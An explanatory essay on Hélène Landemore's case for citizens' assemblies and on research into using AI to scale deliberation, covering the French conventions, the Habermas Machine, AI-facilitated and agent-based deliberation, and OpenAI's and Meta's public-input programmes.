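# Hélène Landemore on AI, citizens' assemblies and who should govern AI

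## Why does Landemore favour citizens' assemblies, and why is their small size a problem?

Hélène Landemore is a political theorist and professor of political science at Yale University. She is best known for arguing that ordinary citizens picked by lottery should do much of the work that elected politicians now do. Political theorists call selection by lottery "sortition", and its main modern form is the citizens' assembly. An assembly is a group of roughly 100 or more people, chosen at random and usually balanced to resemble the population, who hear evidence, debate it and make recommendations. Since about 2022 Landemore has also written about artificial intelligence, asking whether it could extend this kind of discussion from a few hundred people to millions, and whether the public should have a say in how AI develops.

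*Democratic Reason* (2012) defended democracy by arguing that large and varied groups can reach intelligent decisions. *Open Democracy* (2020) described a form of popular rule in which elections are optional. *Politics Without Politicians* (2026), written for general readers, goes further and favours a system with no elected politicians. Landemore also has direct experience of citizens' assemblies. She observed the French Citizens' Convention for Climate of 2019–20 and sat on the governance committee that oversaw the French convention on the end of life of 2022–23.

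### Why she prefers the lottery

*Open Democracy* starts from an objection to elections themselves, rather than to bad politicians or bad campaign law. In a 2021 interview with The Nation, *Can “Lottocracy” Save Democracy From Itself?*, Landemore follows the political theorist Bernard Manin in saying that elections work by a "principle of distinction". Candidates win by standing out through charisma, oratory, looks or other qualities that voters prize. Few people therefore have an equal chance of office, even though everyone has an equal vote, and in practice office often goes to those who can finance a campaign. The classical Athenians considered elections oligarchic for this reason. They kept them for military and administrative posts requiring special skill, and used a lottery to choose juries and the Council of 500, which set the popular assembly's agenda.

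Her second argument is about competence. In her lecture *Open Democracy*, given to a Council of Europe conference shortly before the book came out, she argues that a group's ability to solve problems depends crucially on its members' cognitive diversity, meaning the differences in how they see a problem and reason about it, as well as on their individual ability. Elected representatives tend to share blind spots because they come from a narrow range of social backgrounds. Choosing members at random makes an assembly as diverse as possible.

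Landemore argues that having politicians consult the public more would not be enough, because even well-meaning officials filter what citizens tell them through their own preconceptions. She points to South Africa in 1994, where the government received two million submissions on the new constitution and left most of them unread. In Iceland, citizens drafted a constitution in 2010–11 and voters approved it in a referendum, but parliament never passed it.

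The book's alternative rests on five institutional principles:

- participation rights, such as the right to put a proposal on the legislative agenda or to force a referendum on an existing law
- deliberation, an exchange of reasons and arguments among people treated as equals
- majority rule, for when deliberation does not end in agreement
- democratic representation
- transparency

Democratic representation is where she departs furthest from common usage. A person can represent others, on her account, because a lottery chose them, because they turned up to an open meeting, or because fellow citizens individually handed them their votes. Her central institution is the "open mini-public", a large randomly selected body that sets the agenda or makes law and stays connected to the wider public. ("Mini-public" is the general name for any randomly selected group that deliberates.)

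The list includes voting but not elections. She told The Nation that voting directly on issues is essential to democracy, while voting for people is optional.

### What happened to the French conventions' proposals

Landemore relies heavily on the example of France, where the government twice asked randomly selected citizens to consider a national question. President Emmanuel Macron asked the 150 members of the climate convention how to cut emissions by 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030 "in a spirit of social justice". After nine months of work, they adopted 149 proposals in June 2020.

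Two days after the last session, the polling firm Elabe began asking a sample of 1,000 people about 14 of the convention's measures (*Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat, qu'en pensent les Français ?*, 2020). A majority supported 13 of them. Only 31 per cent favoured the other, a cut in the motorway speed limit from 130 to 110 km/h. That proposal had also divided the convention. Bürgerrat's *Climate Assembly adopts recommendations* reports that 60 per cent of members supported it, which was low compared with the other proposals.

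Landemore says she was "floored" by this result, but the support was uneven. Ninety per cent backed a large cut in synthetic nitrogen fertiliser, and 81 per cent backed heavy investment in rail. Compulsory energy renovation for homeowners got 63 per cent, and a higher charge on polluting cars got 54. Elabe said the near-consensus covered measures with no direct and immediate effect on individuals. Only 27 per cent of respondents said they had a precise idea of what the convention had announced.

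Macron had promised to send the members' proposals to a referendum, to parliament or straight into regulation, but the members chose not to ask for a referendum on their measures. Landemore said they took the hostility they saw on social media for the view of the country, and feared they would lose. She was speaking to Claudia Chwalisz in *Politics Without Politicians*, a 2026 interview with the same title as her book. Chwalisz runs DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies and which Landemore advises.

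Some evidence supports her view that they missed an opportunity. Vernaillen reports in *French Citizens want a referendum on climate measures* that 81 per cent of respondents to another poll wanted a vote on the most important proposals. Landemore also cites Ireland, where about two thirds of voters backed the legalisation of abortion in 2018, close to the share in the citizens' assembly that had recommended it. However, Giraudet (2022), reporting the work of a team that observed the climate convention, concludes that it produced consensus among its members but failed to generate significant support among the broader public. These findings are compatible, because people can tell a pollster that they like a measure and still do nothing to support it. Judging by the polls, the members were probably too pessimistic about their fellow citizens, but they might still have lost a referendum, since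 nobody had yet campaigned against the measures.

The government's record is also mixed. IEA's *Citizen’s Climate Convention in France* reports that Macron committed himself to 146 of the 149 measures, partly through a climate and resilience law that parliament adopted in August 2021. In the fullest count, *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate*, Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025) found that the authorities had implemented 20 per cent of the recommendations as written and another 51 per cent in modified form. The government favoured incentives over regulation and responded more to detailed proposals. The convention had more influence than its critics generally assume, but much less than Macron promised. Landemore told Democracy Technologies, a publication on digital participation, that his promise was unconstitutional.

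The convention on the end of life had about 185 members, who met nine times to consider whether France should allow assisted dying. They recommended legalising assisted suicide and euthanasia under conditions. The government's bill partly followed their recommendations. It used the term "assisted dying" instead of "assisted suicide", which Landemore calls a retreat from the citizens' honesty, and it left out their recommendations on access for minors. Officials had told the members from the first weekend that they were one voice among many and had no legitimacy to decide. To Landemore this felt like "a democratic regression", though she thinks the convention had some influence in the end.

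Her time on the governance committee left her uneasy about her own role, and she asks why its members should decide which citizens get to speak to Macron. She told Chwalisz that a former member recalled the citizens letting the facilitators write the report because they did not trust one another to do it. In 2026 she was helping to organise a Connecticut assembly on property taxes, where the 17 members of the governance committee were to give up their votes on July 11 and leave the remaining decisions to the citizens.

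### Nwanevu's objection

Even if a sovereign assembly of a few hundred citizens governed honestly and competently, most people would have no seat in it. Nwanevu (2026), in *Can We Save Democracy?*, a review of Landemore's latest book for The Nation, argues that her system would disempower voters as well as politicians. She would replace "one person, one vote" with "one person, one lottery ticket", and a losing ticket, he says, is just a piece of paper. The United States has about 270 million adults, so each adult's chance of being drawn for a 500-seat assembly would be about one in 540,000.

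In Landemore's system, people who aren't selected for an assembly are meant to be represented by someone of their age, class and region. Nwanevu doubts that this amounts to representation. People with the same profile disagree, and some argue better than others, so two random assemblies could hear the same question and reach opposite conclusions, leaving it unclear which one represented the public. He also attacks the argument from cognitive diversity. A varied jury may be better at working out whether a man committed murder, but whether the state should execute murderers depends on values, and there may be no right answer for a diverse group to find.

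Landemore had addressed the charge of disempowerment before he made it. Her first answer is that the vote he wants to protect is worth less than he supposes. She described the present system to Chwalisz as "legitimate oligarchy based on popular consent", and in 2021 she called voting for a representative a way of abdicating one's right to take part in making law. Her second, better answer is that people outside the assembly would still vote on issues through referendums and could start or repeal laws by petition. If those votes were binding and easy to trigger, people not selected for the assembly would have a power that American voters now lack at the federal level. Much of this answer depends on the authority of the referendums, which Nwanevu complains the book leaves ambiguous. The climate convention is an awkward precedent, since its members had the chance of a popular vote and declined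 it.

Landemore has less to offer on values. *Democratic Reason* suggests that many apparent clashes of values are really disagreements about facts. That may be true of some disputes over taxes or the size of government, but it is hard to believe of disputes over euthanasia for minors.

Even with binding referendums, most people would vote on the laws without having deliberated about them. This is harder for Landemore to accept than for a critic who cares only about voting, because of her own view of what makes a law legitimate.

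### Can everyone deliberate?

As a deliberative democrat, Landemore holds that a law has legitimacy, the moral authority to command obedience, only if it comes out of public and inclusive deliberation among free and equal people. Counting preferences is not enough. But deliberation only works in small groups. In the draft paper *Can AI bring deliberative democracy to the masses?* Landemore puts the limit somewhere between a few dozen and a few hundred people. Larger societies have to delegate deliberation to a few people, and everyone else obeys laws they had no part in discussing.

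The political scientist James Fishkin describes the difficulty as a trilemma in which mass participation, real deliberation and political equality tend to trade off against one another. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) starts from this trilemma. A random assembly lets its members deliberate as equals but leaves out nearly everybody. A referendum includes everybody equally but doesn't require anyone to deliberate. An open forum can combine mass participation with deliberation, but the people who volunteer are rarely a fair cross-section of the public.

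The early theory did not dwell on this. In 1989, Joshua Cohen described a democratic association whose members justify its terms to each other through public argument among equals. This is roughly a seminar or a jury expanded to a whole society, and Cohen said nothing about representatives. Jürgen Habermas thought that organising a whole society this way was both impractical and wrong. He argued that democratic procedure has to sit within a social life that it does not regulate. Landemore thinks this worry is partly about freedom, because if politics organised the whole of society, people could no longer associate and set their own agendas without political pressure.

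Habermas split public life into two tracks. Track One consists of parliaments, courts and agencies, where participants test proposals by argument and then decide. Track Two is the unorganised discussion in newspapers, cafés and associations, where new ideas and grievances first appear. Parties, the media and public pressure connect the two, letting some ideas through to the formal institutions and holding others back.

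Landemore objects to Track Two, questioning why an unregulated conversation should produce an agenda that deserves any authority. Habermas concedes that unequal power distorts this conversation more easily than it distorts a parliament, and his model assumes more economic equality and sounder media than any actual country has. Some people never get a hearing. Those who do are scattered and poorly placed to act together, while the officials at the centre are few and organised. Landemore doubts that such talk even counts as deliberation. She thinks that when the gap between what people want and what Track One delivers grows too wide, the result is an outburst such as the Brexit vote or the Yellow Vest protests in France.

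This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks informal debate is enough. Habermas's worry about freedom remains, and Landemore partly allows for it by proposing a third track between his two. In this track, large numbers of citizens would deliberate in an organised way to set the agenda, leaving the decisions to Track One.

Other deliberative democrats disagree about whether mass deliberation is necessary. Fishkin accepts the trade-off. He invented the deliberative poll, which surveys a random sample before and after small-group discussion, and he treats the result as good evidence of what the whole public would think if it deliberated. The philosopher Cristina Lafont rejects the trade-off, insisting that there can be "no democratization without improved mass deliberation". Landemore shares Lafont's aim but finds her remedy oddly elitist, because its model is a citizen bringing a grievance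 to the US Supreme Court, where a handful of appointed judges deliberate. When Landemore revised the draft into a chapter, *Can Artificial Intelligence Bring Deliberation to the Masses?*, she answered the title's question with "a qualified yes".

### The Great National Debate

France had already tried large-scale public deliberation, almost without technology. In December 2018, during the Yellow Vest revolt over a rise in fuel tax, Macron announced a Great National Debate. For two months in early 2019, the government invited the whole country to discuss taxation, public services, the ecological transition and democracy. About half a million people went to just over 10,000 local meetings. Residents filled notebooks of grievances in some 16,000 municipalities, and 21 randomly selected assemblies brought together about 1,400 people.

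Landemore's draft puts the number of online contributions at 1.9 million in one passage and 6 million in another. The lower figure is the official one. The minister Sébastien Lecornu told the Assemblée nationale that 475,439 people had made 1,932,881 contributions. Nice-Premium's *The “great debate” in directions and figures* gives the same total but 506,000 contributors, and lists about 1.36 million of the contributions, seven in ten, as answers to closed questions.

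Landemore estimates that around 1.5 per cent of the population took part directly. This is roughly right. Half a million people attended the meetings and half a million took part online, which makes a million in a country of 67 million, assuming few people did both and not counting those who only wrote in the notebooks.

The crowd was large but not representative. Retired people, men and Macron's sympathisers filled the local meetings, while the working-class people from the edges of the cities who had started the Yellow Vest movement mostly stayed away. The participants also exchanged few reasons. The government's website did not let them reply to each other. The meetings had no trained facilitators, and their chairs had usually appointed themselves; Landemore saw the familiar hierarchies of age, gender and race take over. Courant (2019), in *Petit bilan du Grand Débat National*, is harsher,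 writing that the promised debate came to resemble a monologue and that, because nobody ranked the contributions, the government kept control of what came of them.

The 21 random assemblies were the part Landemore admired, and they bear on Nwanevu's point that two assemblies might disagree. By Landemore's count, 18 of them discussed the environment, and 12 of those independently called for a new form of democratic governance to manage the green transition. One of the organisers told her that this agreement persuaded Macron to create the climate convention. The agreement is suggestive, but six of the 18 did not call for this, and new governance is easier to agree on than a carbon tax. Each assembly also drew its members from a different region, and Landemore acknowledges that nobody has yet run parallel assemblies from the same national pool to see whether they converge.

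The organisers made one attempt to connect the crowd with the random samples. On the first evening of each regional assembly, they showed the members an hour of PowerPoint slides on what the debate had produced so far. Landemore could not tell whether the slides influenced what the members said afterwards.

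## How could AI help millions of people deliberate?

The Great National Debate produced more text than officials could read, and private contractors used software to analyse it. In *Can AI bring deliberative democracy to the masses?*, a draft she was circulating by 2022, Landemore rejects an obvious next step, which is to let AI read whatever citizens write and work out what they want.

Landemore discusses a 2009 proposal by Martin Hilbert. Citizens would describe their political views in their own words, an AI would combine the descriptions into a policy platform, and politicians would carry it out. She grants that this would give a much better picture of opinion than a poll does. But citizens wouldn't have to give each other reasons or listen to them, and deliberative democrats think that exchange is what makes a law legitimate. At most, the picture could be a starting point for deliberation.

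Landemore adds in a footnote that researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, were exploring a similar model. She had heard about it from one of them, Christopher Summerfield, in June 2022. The model was almost certainly the Habermas Machine, which has since become the best-known evidence that AI can help people deliberate.

### Mass Online Deliberation

Landemore considers two designs for deliberation as she defines it, in which people exchange reasons. Cyril Velikanov, a retired Russian engineer, devised one of them, which he calls Mass Online Deliberation. Thousands of volunteers, perhaps hundreds of thousands, share a single online space where they post proposals, argue about them, rate them and decide. Nobody could read everything, so algorithms group similar contributions and give each participant an overview. People do most of the other work. The software picks participants at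 random to moderate and to judge proposals, and finds volunteers to translate. Landemore would leave only the judging to people and have AI do the rest, which would save participants time and might persuade more people to join.

When Landemore wrote, only the rating stage had been tested, in a Finnish project she worked on about off-road traffic law. She doubted that the software could work at the scale of a whole country, and she had four doubts about the idea itself.

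Landemore sees several problems with mass deliberation. People would share a room without talking to most of the others in it, which she accepts as unavoidable because deliberation, unlike voting, has to be split into smaller tasks. Even an enormous crowd might be a small fraction of the population. She also suspects that many participants would scroll through the comments and leave the arguing to others, and that people with unpopular views might go along with the emerging consensus.

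Her last doubt is about self-selection. Velikanov relies on a finding by James Fishkin and Robert Luskin that people who joined a deliberative poll differed little from those who declined. But the poll's organisers had first drawn both groups at random, and open processes usually attract a skewed crowd. Landemore is unwilling to let volunteers stand in for the public, though she concedes that a skewed crowd can still do good work. Educated white men write a disproportionate share of Wikipedia, which is remarkably accurate, and Taiwan's government has found workable compromises on Uber and Airbnb through pol.is, an online platform that maps where participants agree.

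### Rotating assemblies

Landemore prefers a design that her published chapter calls "Many Rotating Mini-publics". Organisers would divide the whole population at random into assemblies, online or in person. Within each assembly, people would talk in small groups, changing groups until they had met all the other members. The organisers would then form new assemblies at random, put the same question to them, and repeat the process.

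France has about 67 million people, so assemblies of 100 would mean 670,000 assemblies. In its pure form, the process would continue until everyone had met everyone else. Landemore says this would take too long and that people would keep having the same conversation. A rough calculation, which is not hers, gives a sense of the time needed. Each person would meet at most 99 others per round, so meeting everyone would take at least 676,768 rounds. That is about 2,780 years at a day and a half per round, the length she mentions for the regional assemblies of 2019.

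Landemore therefore considers what share of the population would be enough. People generally accept a referendum if half the electorate votes, and deliberating is more demanding than voting. She concludes that the right share lies between the 1.5 per cent who took part in the Great National Debate and 50 per cent, and that there is a case for 10 to 15 per cent, or 6.7 to 10 million people in France. She admits that the figure is somewhat arbitrary. She also sees a weakness in the comparison with a referendum, because people can't choose to be drawn by lot the way they can choose to vote. Being in the pool by default would have to count as their opportunity to take part.

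Even so, this answers Nwanevu's complaint about lottery tickets better than a single assembly could. He had in mind odds of one in 540,000 of being chosen. If every major question involved a tenth of the population, the average person would take part in one question out of ten.

Landemore's alternative to a percentage is to continue until few new arguments appear, which would take longer on some topics than on others. This test has a clearer purpose, but it may not justify involving millions, since the arguments about the retirement age, for example, might run out after a few thousand people had spoken. Landemore considers the objection that one large assembly and an online consultation would then be enough. She replies that millions of people would still be watching a few hundred deliberate, which was the original complaint. Her reply is a reason to include people even if they have nothing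 new to say, so a percentage, though arbitrary, fits her concern better than the test of new arguments.

### The jobs for AI

AI makes the design less far-fetched mainly by replacing human facilitators. If 6.7 million people met at once in groups of eight, they would need about 840,000 facilitators. Landemore considers human facilitators expensive and often biased, even with training. Stanford University already used an automated facilitator, "Alice", to run online groups of seven or eight, though Landemore describes it as more of a smart clock than an intelligent person.

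Landemore also wants AI to translate, check facts during the discussion and group the arguments so that people can follow them. A deliberative poll at the European Parliament needed what she calls an army of translators for its 23 languages. But some translators also explain the inequalities between speakers and stand up for the weaker side, and she doubts that AI could ever do this well.

Other tasks would be beyond any human staff. An AI could track which arguments people have heard across thousands of groups and tell them when they start repeating themselves. Organisers would use this to test whether new arguments are still emerging, though Landemore notes that they could also ask the participants. An AI could score the quality of a discussion as it happens and call in a human supervisor when the score falls. It could show a group where its members stand, including the dissenters. It could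 also carry a promising idea from one assembly to others before it is dropped for lack of interest.

*AI-enabled deliberative democracy* (2022), a post on the sceptical sortition blog Equality by Lot, mocked this sort of list, calling AI "essentially magic". The criticism was fair in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. Large language models (LLMs), which learn from text to summarise, translate and draft in ordinary language, can now do most of these jobs at least passably, but their effect on the deliberation is less clear.

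Carrying ideas between assemblies is the riskiest job. Ideas can spread because they are good or because they are inflammatory, and Landemore worries that an AI might pick up hostility to immigrants or minorities and spread "populist wildfires". She proposes an ethics committee, to which the AI would have to refer doubtful content, and a right for participants to report breaches and trigger an investigation, but she does not work out the details of either. The committee would decide which ideas millions of people got to hear, and her examples of worrying ideas include some that are true but toxic. She was uneasy about her own power on a French governance committee, and she should be uneasy about this committee's power too.

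Passing ideas between assemblies also weakens one of Landemore's arguments. The sociologist Dominique Schnapper objects that the same group could reach a different result if someone else spoke first. Landemore would answer by showing that parallel assemblies converge, but convergence counts as evidence only if the assemblies reach their conclusions independently. She partly recognizes this, and suggests connecting them once each has reached a consensus or a natural end.

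### The Habermas Machine

The first large test of AI as a mediator came two years later. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, ran experiments with 5,734 people in the UK, most of them in groups of about five. Each person spent five minutes writing an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafted many possible group statements. A second model predicted how each person would rank them, and the system used those predictions to run a simulated election. Participants, who never spoke to one another, ranked the leading statements themselves, wrote criticisms of the winner, and ranked a revised set.

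To compare the system with people, the researchers had one member of each of 75 groups act as mediator. They trained these mediators and promised them a bonus for statements the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. The human mediators were amateurs, so this does not show that the machine would do better than a professional.

To see how opinions changed, the researchers measured the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question, which is zero for an even split and 100 for unanimity. After using the machine, groups moved about eight points towards agreement. Groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions did not move. The machine also gave weight to minority views. Minorities made up 29 per cent of the groups on average, and their views got a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent after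 the criticisms. Opinion still moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

In an exploratory analysis, groups converged similarly when the human mediator had written the better statement. The benefit may therefore come from the procedure, in which a mediator hears each side privately and drafts a statement for all of them. AI adds speed, producing in seconds what took people several minutes.

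The experiment also bears on Schnapper's objection. A representative sample of 200 people met online in small groups for three one-hour sessions, and every group discussed the same nine questions. This is the closest anyone has come to running parallel assemblies drawn from one national pool. On five questions there was some evidence that opinion moved in a consistent direction across groups. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for easier entry for asylum seekers rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Three of the five shifts were statistically marginal, and views on Brexit did not move. The groups also shared a mediator, although the researchers found no sign that its slant explained the changes. The results give Landemore some support, but they fall well short of showing that assemblies reliably agree.

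The Habermas Machine is a borderline case by Landemore's own standard. People have to do more than in Hilbert's scheme, because they must read a statement that reflects other views and say what is wrong with it, but they give their reasons to a machine rather than to each other.

### From five people to millions

In January 2026, Tessler and colleagues revisited Fishkin's trilemma of participation, equality and deliberation with cautious optimism. They think the technical limits on participation are disappearing, since the amount of text an LLM can process at once grew about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2025. But they had tested groups of no more than five people. A statement that pleases a thousand people might be bland, and it would be hard to check that it reflected what those people wrote.

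Their suggested remedy is to work in layers. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the system would look for common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, then among the ten clusters. People could inspect the statements at every level. The scheme is much like Landemore's assemblies without the reshuffling. Nobody had tried it at the time. Ten million people would need seven layers, and each layer could lose some views, most likely the unusual ones. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, imagines 10,000 comments on a transport plan, of which 200 describe its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary could easily fold those 200 into a heading such as "community impact".

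The simulated election gives everyone an equal vote, but the machine has to predict how each person would cast it. Tessler and colleagues warn that its predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express themselves, and that participants could learn to manipulate it by misstating their views. On deliberation, they acknowledge that the machine doesn't check facts or supply evidence, and that people who never meet have little chance to build trust. They also leave open whether people would argue in good faith when the political stakes are real.

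Other researchers have tested AI as a facilitator of live discussion, which is closer to what Landemore had in mind. The most encouraging results come from Stanford's online platform, whose automated moderator Landemore knew as "Alice". *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes how small groups use the platform to run their own video discussions, while software manages the speaking queue and prompts quiet members to speak. In a Finnish trial, researchers randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, by video with a human moderator, or on the platform without one. Opinions shifted similarly in all three groups. A trial in Nepal mostly confirmed this under harder technical conditions.

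Gelauff and colleagues, who built the platform, acknowledge that people drop out more easily online, that some lack a quiet room or the necessary skills, and that nothing online has replaced the coffee break as a place to make friends. About 30,000 people used the platform between 2018 and 2025, less than half of one per cent of the 6.7 million that Landemore's lower threshold would require in France.

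A trial with LLMs as facilitators was more discouraging. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), 879 people in groups of three discussed by text how to divide real money among charities. AI facilitation measurably steered the groups, but it did not significantly improve consensus and left participation as unequal as before. Participants preferred it anyway, which is a reason to be wary of using satisfaction surveys as evidence that AI improves deliberation.

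The most radical way to scale up is to let AI agents deliberate in people's place. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had 746 people help set a budget for AI safety in three ways. They spoke for themselves, sent an agent that had interviewed them, or gave their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone. Most people preferred to speak for themselves, and they changed their minds more when they did, even though the other speakers were all AI agents. The single AI, which is close to the aggregation Landemore rejects, came last. Sending an agent achieved 68 per cent of the gain in satisfaction from the worst option to the best, and 82 per cent of the gain in perceived fairness.

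So agents are a tolerable substitute for people who would otherwise have no say, but they create a new inequality. In nearly 6,000 simulated discussions, Anthis and colleagues found that agents got better results for the people they represented when instructed to write at length or cooperate less. Results also depended on the language model used. Citizens who knew how to instruct an agent, or could afford a better one, would therefore have more influence than others.

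### Do lasting groups matter more?

Some critics think this whole line of research starts from the wrong idea of democracy. In *AI and Democratic Publics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han argue that work on AI and democracy has concentrated on sortition and deliberation and neglected lasting "publics", groups such as parties, movements and associations whose members share a problem and keep working on it. People form their interests within such groups and accept defeats because they expect to fight again, whereas a random assembly disperses after it deliberates.

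Their main example is ISAIAH, a coalition in Minnesota that includes white churches, Islamic centres, childcare workers and Black barbershops. When the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, some members were furious and others approved. They had learned to bargain with each other over years of regular meetings, and the coalition survived to help pass a large package of social legislation in 2023. A randomly selected assembly seems unlikely to manage that.

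The two sides also draw different lessons from the long fight in the United States over the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys. Farrell and Han describe how doctors, patients and donors' families eventually found a compromise that most could accept. Tessler and colleagues open their 2026 paper with the same case, and regret only that it took 20 years. Farrell and Han, who put the time at a decade, think the repeated encounters made agreement possible. If an AI had produced the same compromise in an afternoon, nobody might have been willing to accept it.

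Landemore's best reply is the one she makes to Habermas, that self-organised groups tend to reproduce existing inequalities of power. A lottery can reach someone who belongs to no union, church or party. Farrell and Han admit that lasting publics can go badly wrong, citing the associations that helped the Nazis rise in Weimar Germany. They also allow citizens' juries a "subsidiary role" and think that longer-lasting assemblies would do better. Their view could be reconciled with the draft, which uses mass deliberation to set an agenda and leaves decisions to existing institutions. It is much harder to reconcile with *Politics Without Politicians*, which proposes removing the elected politicians whom parties exist to support.

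Other critics accuse deliberative democrats of "technosolutionism", Evgeny Morozov's term for the belief that technology can fix social problems. They say Landemore and others see the problems of citizens' assemblies as scale, cost and bias, which software can reduce. For these critics, the real problem is that assemblies deal with people one by one, cut off from the organisations that could fight for them, and adding millions of participants would not change that. They add that the Habermas Machine removes the conversation between citizens, and that the companies selling the technology already control much of public debate.

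Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) offer the most useful reply in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*. They want AI to prompt reflection, summarise contributions and keep discussions civil, while people do the judging and AI has no part in formal decisions. Trained staff could not do this work for tens of thousands of people at once, so deliberation without AI would have to stay small. This reply answers the charge where AI supports a conversation between people, as on the Stanford platform. It is a weaker defence of the Habermas Machine, and it does not defend agents that deliberate on someone's behalf.

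The four principles that Enríquez and colleagues propose also don't cover who should own or control the system. Weinberg broadly favours AI-assisted deliberation but shares the critics' concern. He points out that a few private companies control most of the infrastructure, that public bodies seldom have the staff to audit what they buy, and that no international standard exists for such tools. He would fund open-source public platforms and competent officials before spending any more on improving the AI.

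## What have the experiments with AI companies and French assemblies shown?

Who controls the technology is a practical question for Landemore because AI companies have paid for some of the largest experiments in public deliberation. She advised OpenAI on one programme, followed Meta's forums closely, and cites two exercises by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. In France she worked with Make.org, a civic technology firm.

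Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a way to compare such exercises. Their "Democracy Levels", modelled on the levels of autonomy for self-driving cars, measure how much power over a decision an organisation has handed to a democratic process:

- Level 0: the organisation decides alone.
- Level 1: the public informs the decision, but the organisation picks the question and interprets the answer.
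- Level 2: the public process produces a finished rule, which takes effect unless the organisation amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance.
- Level 3: the result is binding, provided it is feasible.
- Level 4: binding processes start automatically when a set condition is met.
- Level 5: the democratic system also controls when and how to use such processes.

A higher level isn't always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that an organisation could bind itself to the decision of a badly informed or unrepresentative group, so they assess the quality of the process separately.

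### OpenAI's grants

In May 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in letting the public decide how AI systems should behave. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) suggested questions such as when a chatbot should give medical advice. Each team had to test a prototype on at least 500 people, publish a report and release its code. OpenAI did not intend the results to be binding, "at least for now". Landemore was on the board of academic advisers. In *Fostering More Inclusive Democracy with AI* (2023), she writes that the board helped to write the call and choose the winners from nearly 1,000 applications.

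One winner was Recursive Public, a project by the British think tank Chatham House, the Taiwanese civic technology community vTaiwan and the AI Objectives Institute. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes how about 1,000 people used Polis, the opinion-mapping platform known for its use in Taiwan, to vote on short statements about AI governance and add their own. An AI tool grouped similar arguments, and researchers checked its work by analysing the results themselves. Disputed subjects then went to a second round, which asked whether an AI's answers on matters such as women's rights should vary with local law and culture.

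People agreed easily on priorities in the first round, when 307 of 389 statements reached at least 70 per cent agreement. Agreement was less common on the narrower question about culture, where 43 of 75 statements reached that level in the Taiwanese group and only 2 of 51 in an international youth group. An AI company could not easily turn two of the participants' votes into one rule. They voted 195 to 74 against having ChatGPT follow the laws of a country that does not respect human rights, but 144 to 106 for having AI tools reflect religious traditions in very religious countries.

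The participants were volunteers. In the main international group, about 65 per cent were men, 52 per cent came from the UK and about half worked in or around AI, so they could not represent the public in the way Landemore wants. They also voted on one another's statements without discussing them. Devine and colleagues acknowledge that the exercise lacked an equivalent to the decision by Taiwan's parliament that normally ends vTaiwan's own exercises. They advise connecting future deliberations to outcomes that matter to participants.

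In January 2024, OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) announced a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into the company's models. It also reported difficulties from the ten projects. Opinions often changed, sometimes from one day to the next, and people recruited online tended to be more optimistic about AI.

OpenAI next published a survey, *Collective alignment* (2025), in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of a set of prompts and explained their choices. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the proposed changes,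 postponed others and rejected the rest, without asking the participants whether it had understood them.

This was level 1 at most. It was also further from deliberation than some of the projects OpenAI had funded, because everyone answered alone. OpenAI concedes that people judged each behaviour in isolation and that more consequential changes would need more deliberation. In the 2026 essay *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore complains that the grant programme never led to anything close to what OpenAI's reach could support. Her complaint is hard to dispute, since ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by then.

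### Meta's Community Forums

Meta, which owns Facebook, came much closer to deliberation as Landemore defines it. Its Community Forums use Fishkin's deliberative poll, and his laboratory at Stanford helps design and run them. Landemore did not organise them, but she told Democracy Technologies in 2024 that she was "relatively close" to the people who did.

The largest forum, in December 2022, was about bullying and harassment in virtual reality. Over a weekend, participants alternated between small-group video discussions on Stanford's automated platform and question sessions with experts who held competing views. They considered 56 proposals, with arguments for and against. A control group of similar size answered the same questionnaires without deliberating.

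The main issue was how far Meta should police private, members-only spaces. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll®* shows that support for giving platform owners access to video from these spaces rose from 59 to 71 per cent. Support for acting against the creators of spaces with repeated bullying rose from 57 to 67 per cent, but only 43 per cent wanted to remove such spaces altogether. Participants did about ten percentage points better on factual questions after deliberating, and 79 per cent were confident that Meta would take the results seriously.

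In *Improving People’s Experiences Through Community Forums* (2022), Meta described the recommendations as non-binding but promised to publish a response. The clearest result Meta reports is "mute assist", a speech-detection tool for creators of public virtual worlds. This changed a product, but the forum had concentrated on private spaces.

Later forums dealt with chatbots and AI agents, and they were much smaller, as Meta's own figures show:

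| Forum | Countries | Participants | Average per country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment in virtual reality, 2022 | 32 | 6,488 | 203 |
| Generative AI, 2023 | 4 | 1,545 | 386 |
| Generative AI, 2024 | 5 | 887 | 177 |
| AI agents, 2025 | 2 | 503 | 252 |

Landemore noticed the decline early. She said the 2023 forum had cost a third as much as the first, and expected Meta to stop if it saw no profit in continuing. Meta has not stopped, and it shared the 2025 forum with five other companies, including Microsoft. The samples within each country haven't consistently shrunk either. But Meta has given up the global reach, the part that most excited her.

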